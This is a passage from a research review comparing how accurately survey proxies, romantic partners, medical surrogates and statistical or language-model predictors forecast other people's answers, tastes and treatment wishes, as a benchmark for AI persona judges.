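This design also provides the kind of benchmark that persona judges need. When people answered about themselves twice, 91.8% of their answers matched. When one answer came from the person and the other from a proxy, 88.2% matched. This gives a normalised accuracy of 0.96 (88.2/91.8), but someone who said "no disability" every time would have matched about 83% of the self-reports. The proxies closed a little over half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. They lived with the person they were describing,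 and most of the earlier questions had been about that person's physical and mental difficulties.

### What a caregiver cannot see

Lee and colleagues suggest that proxies reported less disability because they know only about problems they can observe or that the person has mentioned. For example, someone who has back pain all day but never complains may seem healthy to the rest of the household.

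When patients are old or ill, the error tends to be in the opposite direction. *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* examined people on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Proxies reported more limitations than patients did in physical, emotional, mental and social functioning. The bias was large for questions about private matters, things nobody else can observe, or complicated judgements, but there was none for sight and hearing. The pattern was the same regardless of how the proxy was related to the patient.

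An analyst can't fix proxy answers by adding or subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the error depends on who is reporting and about whom. In Lee and colleagues' second round, household members reported less disability than people reported about themselves. A correction for that error would make the Medicare proxies' answers worse.

Body weight is only partly visible to others, since a spouse can see roughly how heavy someone is but may not know the exact weight. *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey* reports that in the 1996 survey, the average body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) was 25.3 from proxy reports and 26.0 from self-reports. Reported heights did not differ, so the gap came from weight. The survey stopped using proxies the following year, and the average index suddenly rose, probably for that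 reason. Someone unaware of the new rule could mistake the rise for real weight gain.

### How observers fill the gaps

Proxies rarely decline to answer a question just because they didn't witness the behaviour. In *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, Schwarz and Wellens (1994) used a series of experiments, supported by the US Census Bureau, to explain how proxies arrive at an answer. They started from an old finding in psychology that people explain their own actions by the situation they were in, but other people's actions by what those people are like. They proposed that survey answers follow the same pattern. A man asked how much television he watched yesterday can remember that he was out until ten. His wife, if she doesn't remember the evening, may reason that he watches a lot of television and base her answer on that.

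Recordings of people thinking aloud fit this account. When people gave their own opinions of political groups such as labour unions, 42% of their reasoning drew on features of the group and 14% on features of themselves. When they predicted someone else's opinions, 11% of their reasoning drew on features of the group and 38% on features of that person.

People who answer for someone else from a general impression should give answers that are more consistent with each other than that person's own. Schwarz and Wellens asked 132 shoppers in Mannheim how much they, or their spouses, liked three German political parties. Shoppers' own ratings of the main conservative and social democratic parties were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, but the correlation in their ratings for their spouses was −0.57, meaning that they tended to rate one party lower when they rated the other higher.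 Most of the shoppers were women, so part of the difference could be that men's views are more consistent than women's.

Observers can also be expected to underestimate how much a person's behaviour varies. Twenty couples estimated how much television they and their partners watched on a typical day, and how much they had watched the day before. The typical-day and previous-day estimates correlated at 0.52 when people reported on themselves and 0.83 when they reported on their partners. In another experiment, some students described their own best, worst and typical weeks for habits such as snacking, and others described their partners' weeks. Those describing themselves placed the best and worst weeks much further from the typical week.

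For this reason, Schwarz and Wellens warn against treating the internal consistency of proxy answers as a sign of quality. The warning applies more strongly to persona judges, because many of them receive a general description of a person and no information about particular occasions.

Some of the theory's predictions have failed. It implies that self-reports and proxy reports should agree best about usual behaviour, because both then rely on a general impression of the person. But in a survey of 271 couples, partners' reports correlated at only 0.40 for how many books one of them usually reads for pleasure in a month, and at −0.05 for days usually missed through illness. Agreement was far higher for the past year (0.84 and 0.95) than for the past month (0.14 and 0.17). Schwarz and Wellens had predicted this contrast, because people forget the details of distant events and have to infer them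 as an observer would. A simpler cause may be that one bad cold can dominate a month, whereas a year's total better separates the often ill from the rarely ill, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. High agreement also doesn't show that either partner is right.

### Which questions proxies answer well

The most useful predictor of agreement between a proxy and the person they answer for is whether the proxy can observe the answer. In *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022) put the same questions to both members of 35 pairs who lived together. Pairs agreed most about email and text messages, which housemates send each other. Fewer than half agreed on whether the person looked at health records online, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would agree half the time. Friends and housemates agreed slightly more often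 than relatives, so being related did not guarantee that a proxy knew the answer.

Agreement also varied with the form of the question. Exact agreement ranged from 36% to 100% on yes-or-no questions, from 23% to 55% on rating scales, and from 21% to 30% on questions that asked for a number. Many of the mismatches on rating scales were small, and counting answers one point apart as matches raised the range to 54% to 87%.

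Sharing an activity improves agreement between partners' reports more than discussing it does. Schwarz and Wellens report results from a study of Illinois couples by Sudman and colleagues. In telephone interviews, the partners' reports of behaviour correlated at 0.49 on average for topics they often discussed and 0.41 for other topics. The correlation was 0.62 for activities they often shared and 0.48 for those they didn't. Sharing made a much larger difference in face-to-face interviews, where the correlations were 0.78 and 0.29. Discussion made about as much difference for opinions as for behaviour, with telephone correlations of 0.47 for topics the partners often discussed and 0.38 for others.

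By these standards, a person's choice between two chatbot answers is hard for anyone else to report. People usually read the answers alone, nobody else sees what they liked about the one they chose, and few would mention it at home.

Proxy answers can be more accurate or less accurate when a topic is sensitive. A proxy has less reason to be embarrassed, which may be why Berk and colleagues' proxies did better on stigmatised conditions. But people also hide embarrassing things from those they live with, and a proxy may want to protect a relative's reputation. *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review of ways to get more honest survey answers, found no form of proxy question that reliably reduced the pressure to give a respectable answer. It also notes that proxies often struggle to report another person's emotions and attitudes, and that their own beliefs can influence their answers.

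## The human benchmark for tastes: spouses and partners

A persona judge has to predict tastes, such as which film a husband would enjoy, which is different from reporting facts, such as what he earned last month. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how well couples predict each other's tastes since at least the 1980s. Each partner predicts how the other will rate foods, films, furniture or opinions, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real ratings. Few stand-ins know the person better than a partner does, so these tests give a rough idea of how much personal knowledge helps.

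### What partners add to the popular answer

Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd recruited 58 couples for *Older but not wiser* (2010). Thirty-eight were young (on average, 24 years old and together for two years) and 20 were older (on average, 69 years old and together for 41). Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchenettes on a four-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking, then predicted their partner's ratings from a separate cubicle. The researchers chose fairly obscure items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't just remember what their partner had said about them. Six to eight weeks later, 100 of the 116 participants rated everything again.

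These are the percentages of ratings that each method got exactly right.

| Method | All | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Copying one's own rating | 34.5 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| Predicting as the partners did | 40.2 | 42.2 | 36.5 |
| Giving the most popular rating | 39.9 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| The target person's own retest | 53.1 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
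| What the partners thought they scored | 61.7 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

Partners were only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority baseline that guesses the most popular rating for each item. They closed about 2% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Reporting only their normalised accuracy of 0.76 (40.2/53.1) would have hidden this, since the majority baseline gets 0.75.

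The younger couples closed 11% of their gap, but the older couples did 7.6 points worse than the most popular rating among people their age. With a separate baseline for each age group, the most popular rating is right 41.8% of the time overall, more often than the partners are.

This comparison is a little unfair to the partners because the baseline again comes from the same ratings it is tested against, which matters in a small group. If 40 people rated each item at random, the most popular rating for each item would still match the ratings of about 33% of them.

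The partners also didn't know which ratings were most popular. When they predicted the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex at the second session, the younger participants picked the most popular rating for only 33.4% of the items, and the older ones for 44.4%. So partners must have used some personal knowledge to reach 40.2%. But a developer who has survey data does know the popular answers, and has no reason to use a stand-in that predicts no better than those answers do.

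Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, found a clearer benefit from knowing the person. They asked 199 newlywed couples which of 12 restaurant dishes they would order and which their partner would order. People identified 78% of the dishes their partner would order and 62% of those the partner wouldn't. On average people would order 66% of the dishes, so overall accuracy was roughly 73%, against 66% for someone who always answered yes. Someone who knew how popular each dish was could do better than 66%, so the benefit of knowing the partner is probably smaller than seven points.

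Partners also greatly overestimated how well they knew each other. Scheibehenne and colleagues had told their 58 couples that random guessing would get 25% right, and the partners still thought they had got 61.7% right. That is higher than the 53.1% of ratings that people repeated when they rated the same items again. The people whose ratings were being guessed expected their partners to get 63.9% right.

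### Whether long relationships help

*Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018), a much larger study, reached a different conclusion about older couples. It included 2,854 partners from a nationally representative German household panel, who had been together for 29 years on average. Each couple rated, from 1 to 7, six everyday foods from a list of 18 that included honey and tofu sausage. Each partner also predicted the other's ratings.

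Partners' predictions were off by 1.06 points on average. Two ratings picked at random from a seven-point scale differ by about 2.3 points, so partners did far better than chance. But guessing the average rating for everyone can also produce small errors. Ratings for sliced apples, the most popular food, had a standard deviation of 1.35, so always guessing the mean would miss by at most 1.35 points on average. We therefore can't tell from the 1.06-point error alone how much partners knew about each other.

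In the panel, couples who had been together longer predicted slightly better, with an error 0.15 points smaller for thirty more years together. Among the 58 couples, however, the young ones predicted 5.7 percentage points more of the ratings correctly than the older ones.

There are several likely reasons for the disagreement:

- The older couples in the small study differed from the young ones in age as well as in time together. Failing memory or hearing, or habits particular to their generation, could have lowered their scores. The panel was large enough to separate age from relationship length, and once length was in the analysis, age added nothing.
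- The small study used obscure dishes, films and kitchenettes, while the panel used common foods. Someone who has shared breakfast with a partner for 30 years has seen how they feel about honey, but has to work out how they would feel about an unfamiliar omelette.
- The 58 couples were a convenience sample, and people in new relationships may be unusually attentive to each other. In that case the young couples' scores were exceptionally good, rather than the older couples' exceptionally bad.

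The panel is better evidence about everyday foods, but long-standing partners may still do worse on things they have never discussed. Neither study followed the same couples over time, and some couples who understood each other badly may have separated well before their thirtieth year together. Either way, the length of a relationship is a very weak predictor of how accurate a partner will be.

### Which preferences are easy to predict

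Both studies found that partners predict strong preferences better than weak ones. The 58 couples got 43.8% right when the target person had chosen either end of the scale, and 37.7% when the target had chosen one of the two middle ratings. In the panel, the error fell by 0.23 points for each point between the rating and the middle of the scale, after adjusting for the other factors. We would expect the opposite from people who guess near the middle, since extreme ratings leave more room for large errors.

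Partners were also less accurate about a person's unusual tastes, which are the ones a personalised chatbot most needs to get right. In the panel, their error rose by 0.13 points for each point that a person's rating differed from the average for that food.

The 58 couples also did better where partners agreed, correctly predicting 57.4% of those ratings and 31.2% of the ratings on which they differed. This is weak evidence that partners know each other's tastes, because anyone who copies their own rating will be right whenever the two agree.

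Partners also predicted consistent ratings better. In the small study, they correctly predicted 45.5% of the ratings that the target person repeated in the second session and 34.0% of those that changed. Partners got 45.8% right for foods, 41.5% for films and 33.1% for kitchenettes. Scheibehenne and colleagues found the same order when they counted only repeated ratings, so inconsistency doesn't explain why some categories were harder. They suggest that couples learn most about each other's tastes in areas that matter in daily life.

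Researchers have disagreed about whether likes or dislikes are easier to predict. In the panel, likes were slightly easier to predict, even after adjusting for how common and how strong each preference was. Pollmann and Scheibehenne showed that much of the disagreement comes from which preference is more common. After reducing the 58 couples' ratings to like or dislike, they found that partners predicted likes better for foods, where people liked 64% of the items, and dislikes better for kitchenettes, where people liked only 41%.

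Pollmann and Scheibehenne also argue that partners have more specific knowledge of each other's rarer preferences. They base this on the ratio of correct guesses to the number expected by chance, which for the newlyweds was 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes. But when each item is classed as either a like or a dislike, the number of correct guesses above chance is the same for both, so anyone who beats chance gets a higher ratio for whichever has the smaller expected number. Suppose a man would order 8 of 12 dishes. His wife names 9 that he would order and gets 7 right, where random guessing would get 6 (9 × 8/12). She names the other 3 as dishes he would refuse and gets 2 right, where random guessing would get 1 (3 × 4/12). She is one dish better than chance in both cases, but her ratio is 1.17 for likes and 2.00 for dislikes. The higher ratio for dislikes is therefore not evidence that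 partners know more about each other's rarer preferences, although both ratios do show that they beat chance.

### How far to rely on one's own taste

Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), found that people think a response is more common when they would give it themselves. Using one's own preference to guess another person's is called projection, and relatives also do it when they predict a patient's wishes. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, questioned whether projection is the mistake psychologists often took it to be. It does not always make predictions worse, because people are often right to think that others resemble them.

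In 1986, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale used a model called anchoring and adjustment to describe how spouses predict each other's preferences. A woman predicting her husband's interest in a new product starts from her own interest, the anchor, and adjusts it for what she knows about how he differs from her. In the study's data, the correlation between spouses' predictions and their partners' actual preferences was only 0.27.

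How far should she adjust if she knows nothing about him except that couples tend to be somewhat alike? Put both ratings on a standard scale by subtracting the product's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average. Call her rating x and his y, and let s be the correlation between partners' ratings. If she predicts his rating as w times her own, her average squared error is

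1 − 2ws + w² = (1 − s²) + (w − s)².

The first bracket does not depend on the weight she chooses. The second reaches its minimum of zero when w equals s, so the best weight on her own taste is the correlation between partners. She overprojects if she uses a larger weight and wastes information if she uses a smaller one.

Suppose a product's average rating is 4 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a woman gives it a 7. If partners' tastes correlate at 0.3, her best guess for her partner's rating is 4 + 0.3 × 3, or 4.9. The next table shows the average squared error when she multiplies her difference from the average by weights other than 0.3 as well, where 1.00 is the error from always guessing the average.

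| Weight on own taste | Partners correlate at 0.3 | Partners correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 (copy own rating) | 1.40 | 0.80 |

Copying one's own rating to predict a partner's beats guessing the average only if the partners' ratings correlate above 0.5. When partners are only slightly alike, even the best weight on one's own rating improves the guess little. The correlation between guesses and actual ratings can't show whether people give their own ratings too much weight, because multiplying every guess by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

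If she also has evidence about her husband's taste, she should use it, and rely less on her own taste where it adds little to that evidence. A persona judge can make a similar mistake by staying too close to what the same model would choose without a persona. A developer can check for this by measuring how well the model's default ratings correlate with the target people's ratings.

Real couples are less alike than they may think. In the study of 58 couples, partners gave identical ratings to 34.5% of the items, while people of the same age and opposite sex who weren't partners matched on 30.5%. Assuming that a stranger shared one's own ratings would therefore have achieved most of the same improvement over the 25% chance level, because many people share the popular tastes.

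In the same study, older participants relied on their own taste about as often as younger ones when it was a good guide to their partner's, but were much less able to tell when it wasn't. Younger participants' predictions matched their own ratings on 57.9% of the items where the two partners agreed and on 37.2% of those where they differed. For older participants, the figures were 56.4% and 48.0%.

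Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), note that Hoch's married couples would have predicted each other's opinions more accurately if they had projected completely, assuming that their partner shared all their own opinions. But Eyal and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave new couples opinion statements from the same source. Predictions made without special instructions missed by 1.46 points on a seven-point scale, whereas full projection would have missed by 1.77 points, the difference between the partners' own opinions. That group had only about 20 couples, but the result shows that full projection isn't a safe rule, because its accuracy depends on how alike the partners are.

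### When familiarity gets in the way

Knowing someone well can even make predictions worse. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, ran experiments with couples who had been together for more than two years on average, according to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*. Each person predicted which bedroom furniture their partner would like, but half were told they were predicting a stranger's taste. That half tended to predict better. Both groups were actually predicting their partner's taste, so the difference can't be due to strangers being easier to predict.

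In other experiments, the participants learned their partner's real opinion after every prediction. Tests showed that they had taken in the information, and they changed how much they projected, but they didn't use what they had learned about the products. Lerouge and Warlop conclude that people relied instead on older knowledge of their partner, much of which had little to do with furniture. Someone who believes they are judging a stranger has no such memories and has to rely on general knowledge and the feedback. Couples with similar tastes were the exception, and predicted well by relying on their own opinions.

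Partners may know especially little about each other's taste in furniture, as the 58 couples did about kitchenettes. For everyday foods, older knowledge is often what a partner needs. But the experiments suggest that a few ratings of similar products can be more useful than years of general acquaintance, provided that the stand-in uses those ratings.

### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

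People are often advised to put themselves in others' shoes to understand them. When Eyal and colleagues described their tests to 336 online workers, 68% expected people who did this to be more accurate. The researchers then tested this in 25 experiments. The first 15 used standard tests with strangers, such as reading emotions from photographs and spotting fake smiles. Nine more mostly had people predict the preferences or opinions of partners or strangers, and the last compared imagining another person's perspective with asking them about it.

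Five of the experiments tested couples. In each, some participants used whatever method they liked, while others were told to imagine being their partner. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

| What couples predicted | Average error: own method | Average error: imagining | Exactly right: own method | Exactly right: imagining | Thought they got right: own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 activities | 1.21 | 1.15 | 11.9 | 13.0 | 23.6 |
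| 37 activities, repeated | 1.13 | 1.33 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| 21 opinions | 1.56 | 1.52 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| 21 opinions, repeated | 1.71 | 1.71 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13.4 |
| 20 opinions | 1.46 | 1.71 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 12.6 |

Imagining led to significantly larger errors in two of these experiments and significantly more exact matches in one. The couples' pooled results show no reliable effect. Across all 25 experiments, imagining made people slightly less accurate.

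The experiments show that an extra instruction to imagine being another person adds no information when participants are already trying to predict that person's answers. They don't show that thinking about the other person is useless, because the comparison groups were doing that too. Many persona prompts contain a similar instruction, and these results give no reason to expect it to help, although a language model might respond differently than people do.

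In one experiment, participants also predicted strangers' opinions. Those using their own method got 4.6 of 21 opinions exactly right for their partners and 3.4 for strangers, but thought they had got 13.4 and 8.3 right. Knowing the person added about one correct answer, but participants' estimates were about five higher for partners than for strangers.

The final experiment by Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, and had one member of each couple predict the other's views on 20 statements, including one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used their own method. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about either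 all 20 statements or half of them.

| Method | Exactly right, of 20 | Average error | Correlation | Thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | 4.90 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 0.39 | 13.48 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 0.66 | 13.53 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 14.45 |
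| Asking about every statement | 8.60 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 14.80 |

Asking about every statement raised the number of exact matches by three-quarters. People who asked about half the statements improved only on those they had discussed, partly because the statements were meant to be unrelated. With related statements, an answer to one would probably help predict another, as with someone's views on living in Paris and living in Rome.

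Even people who had just heard all their partner's opinions matched only 43% of the ratings exactly. They had heard the opinions in conversation and had to turn them into numbers themselves, and two people may disagree about whether the same opinion counts as "somewhat agree" or "agree".

The participants barely noticed how much asking had helped them. Across all the groups, they thought they had got an average of 13.71 statements right, but the actual average was 6.20. More confident participants were not reliably more accurate, as the correlation between the number they thought they had right and the number they did was 0.15. This correlation compares different people, so a person's confidence might still help identify which of their own answers are right.

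Misplaced confidence may also stop people from asking questions. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) describes three experiments in which people could question another person before predicting their answers. In the first, participants predicted how happy someone would be with various divisions of money, and could message that person at any time. Only 12 of 46 asked anything relevant. Asking didn't improve their predictions, but it had little chance to, because the researchers scored the predictions against the average ratings of 26 other people.

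Asking did improve accuracy in the other two experiments, which covered opinions about prices and attitudes on a wide range of topics. But only 23% of people asked thoroughly about prices, and 12.5% about attitudes. Confidence in their own predictions made people less likely to ask, and telling them that asking was the best strategy didn't change that.

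## The human benchmark for medical treatment: relatives and statistical predictors

When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a relative to decide about treatment. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, this surrogate should predict what the patient would have chosen and choose that, even if the surrogate would want something else.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) describes the usual order of rules for surrogates. If the patient has left an *advance directive*, a document that records their treatment wishes, the surrogate should follow it instead of guessing. Without one, the surrogate applies substituted judgement, or chooses whatever is best for the patient if they know too little about the patient's wishes.

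*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. Accuracy tests can address only the question.

### How researchers test surrogates

Studies of surrogates use patients who can still answer for themselves. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) give a typical example in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The patient imagines that a stroke has left them in a coma on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. The patient then says whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer, and the researchers count the matches.

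Real decisions are probably harder than these tests. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that a grieving relative may reason less clearly and have more trouble understanding the medical facts, so the tests may overstate surrogates' accuracy.

The patient's answer may also be out of date by the time anyone needs it. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, cite a study in which a quarter of participants changed their preferences within two years. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review estimating that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. We can't use either figure to normalise a surrogate's accuracy, because both give the share of people who changed, not the share of answers that stayed the same.

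### How often relatives are right

The most widely cited figure comes from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review*, which found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. The review pooled 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those who got the role as next of kin.

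*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a newer review, reports a similar figure for dementia. It included 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates predict patients' preferences and values. Among the studies that reported percentages, median accuracy was 71%, and about half fell between 64% and 75%. The highest figure, 100%, came from only eight pairs.

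That median combines different questions. Some studies asked about feeding tubes, others about moving into residential care or about which values matter to the patient. One study's 75% measures whether patients and surrogates agreed on the fact of which planning activities had taken place. The same Wisconsin couples also appear in two separate analyses.

The 68% and 71% figures are hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which the surrogates in Bryant and colleagues' stroke study never beat. Moorman and colleagues examined the same problem in a much larger sample of 2,750 married couples, in which one partner had graduated from a Wisconsin high school in 1957. Both partners imagined having a serious illness with very low chances of survival, first while mentally intact but in severe, constant pain, and then with little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people.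 In each case they chose between continuing all treatment and stopping everything that would prolong life, and the graduates also predicted their spouse's choice.

| | Severe pain | Cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Couples in which both wanted the same | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Spouses who would stop treatment | 79.9% | 92.5% |

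The kappas are calculated from the two rows above them. The majority baseline, in the last row, scores about six percentage points higher than the graduates in both scenarios. If the graduates had simply given their own preferences, they would have scored about three points lower on pain and no lower on cognitive impairment.

These figures leave out "I don't know" answers, which made up 9.3% of the graduates' predictions about pain. Clayton and colleagues list another analysis of the same couples that counted uncertain answers separately, in which only 62% to 77% of predictions were accurate. Anyone comparing a surrogate with a model therefore needs to know whether both could answer "I don't know" and how the researchers scored those answers.

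### What partners think they know

Swiss partners were also right less often than if they had always predicted the most common answer. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners also took part. When asked whether they would forgo life-prolonging measures if doctors thought they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, 94.6% said yes. Their partners predicted the answer correctly 81.3% of the time and wrongly 8.4% of the time, and most of the others ticked "I have no idea".

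Opinion was more divided on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. In their current state of health, 63.3% of people wanted it, and 27.3% predicted their partner's wish incorrectly. The survey also covered 11 broader wishes, such as choosing where to die or not being a burden, each rated on a four-point scale of importance. On average, people predicted 5.1 of their partner's 11 ratings exactly, and correctly predicted whether the wish was important or unimportant for 8.6 of them.

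More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On the three treatment questions, people who thought they knew their partner's wishes very well got about half a question more right than people who admitted to knowing little. Part of that gap may arise because people who felt unsure probably ticked "no idea" more often, which earned no points. Still, 42% of people who thought they knew their partner's wishes were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner. Meier and colleagues add that some couples may have filled in the questionnaires together, which would make respondents look more accurate than they were.

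### Whether talking beforehand helps

The evidence conflicts on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. The 2006 review found no improvement from prior discussion. In Wisconsin, half of the spouses had discussed their wishes with the graduate, and 30% had legally appointed the graduate to decide for them. Graduates in either group were no more accurate than those outside it.

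Clayton and colleagues, however, count five articles in which planning or discussion helped. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with an average 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. If accuracy were 60% without such a conversation, it would be about 74% with one. In a smaller 1997 study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher did better than those who did not.

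Most of this evidence compares people who chose to talk with people who didn't. Couples who discuss death in detail may also be closer, better educated or clearer about what they want, and any of these could make prediction easier. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to talk or not at random. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran one to test whether written directives help surrogates understand patients' wishes. According to Moorman and colleagues, surrogates who had a discussion with the patient as part of the trial predicted no better than those in the control group.

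The trial deserves more weight than the comparisons, but it does not prove that discussion never helps. People who had already made plans were the most likely to take part, so their surrogates may have had less to learn. Moorman and colleagues also cite a successful trial in which a health professional guided the discussion shortly before major surgery, when the decision was specific and imminent. In the experiment by Eyal and colleagues on couples' opinions, asking a partner questions improved predictions only on the statements the couple had discussed. A surrogate may similarly learn little about a patient's wishes on antibiotics for pneumonia from a general talk about not wanting to "end up on machines".

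Discussing preferences may have benefits even if it doesn't reduce errors. In one analysis that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates were less often uncertain when the patient had discussed their preferences with someone, but they made just as many errors.

### When surrogates report their own wishes

Relatives, like couples predicting each other's tastes, tend to project their own preferences. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin and colleagues, 2001) tested in two studies whether surrogates' own treatment preferences influence their predictions. Moorman and colleagues list it among three papers in which surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than the patients' preferences did. In the Wisconsin data, under a statistical model that allowed for reporting errors, graduates' underlying preferences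 correlated at 0.85 with what they said they wanted and at 0.74 with what they said their spouses wanted.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied surrogates who had wrongly predicted what seriously ill patients wanted. Of 144 surrogates who were wrong about CPR, 62.5% had projected, meaning they predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% had projected. These percentages don't show how much projection reduces accuracy, because they leave out surrogates who projected and were right. A surrogate who always projected would score 100% on this measure, however accurate they were.

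Surrogates can also want something different for a patient than they would want in the patient's place. Batteux and colleagues asked 12 older couples about a burdensome treatment that was their only chance of survival, lowering the chance of recovery in steps from 90% to 10%. People accepted the treatment for their partner at a chance of recovery about nine percentage points lower than they would accept for themselves. In interviews, nearly all said they meant to follow their partner's wishes, but many also wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. The sample is tiny, but Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted that someone else's preferences were similar to their own, then chose more cautiously for that person. A surrogate who can predict the patient's choice may therefore still decide differently.

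### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

If always giving the popular answer does as well as asking a relative, a hospital could in principle use that answer directly. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007 with what they called a population-based treatment indicator. They drew on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said that they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. From these they wrote a simple rule:

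- If treatment offers at least a 1% chance of a life in which the patient can reason, remember and communicate, predict that the patient wants it.
- Otherwise, predict that the patient would refuse.

Many of the published scenarios gave no figures for the chance of recovery. For these, the rule predicted acceptance if the wording was hopeful and refusal if it was gloomy. The researchers then applied the rule to scenarios from earlier studies that reported both how accurate surrogates had been and how many patients wanted the treatment.

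The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above the 68% in the full review, probably because the comparison favoured easier scenarios about familiar conditions and treatments. The rule is a majority baseline drawn mostly from other people, so it benefits less from hindsight than the baselines calculated from the Wisconsin and Swiss data.

The rule and the relatives were equally accurate, but they may have been right about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, whereas a relative might know about that wish. A relative might also wrongly predict an unusual wish for a patient whose wishes are ordinary. We can't tell from the published totals how often each happens, or whether a relative who knew the most common answer would predict better than the rule alone or a relative without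 that knowledge.

Shalowitz and colleagues expected the rule to improve once it took account of characteristics such as age, sex and religion. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, values, experiences and treatment wishes, and fit a statistical model to the answers. For an incapacitated patient, the model would estimate the probability that someone with the patient's characteristics would want a given treatment.

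A working version came much later, when *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained three models to predict whether a person would want CPR. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues also analysed. One model used only demographics, another used information a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6% on people whose answers the models had not been trained on.

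If about 63% of this larger group wanted CPR, as in Meier and colleagues' sample, always predicting yes would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model would then have gained seven or eight percentage points from information about the individual. Partners in this survey could say that they had no idea, which makes the model's lead over them less impressive, and the size of that lead depends on how those answers are scored.

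### Predictors built on language models

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes a more personalized version, in which a language model would learn from a patient's own digital records and then predict their treatment choices, acting as a persona judge for medicine. Three recent tests are relevant, though none trains a model on a patient's records and compares its predictions with those of the patient's relatives.

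In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

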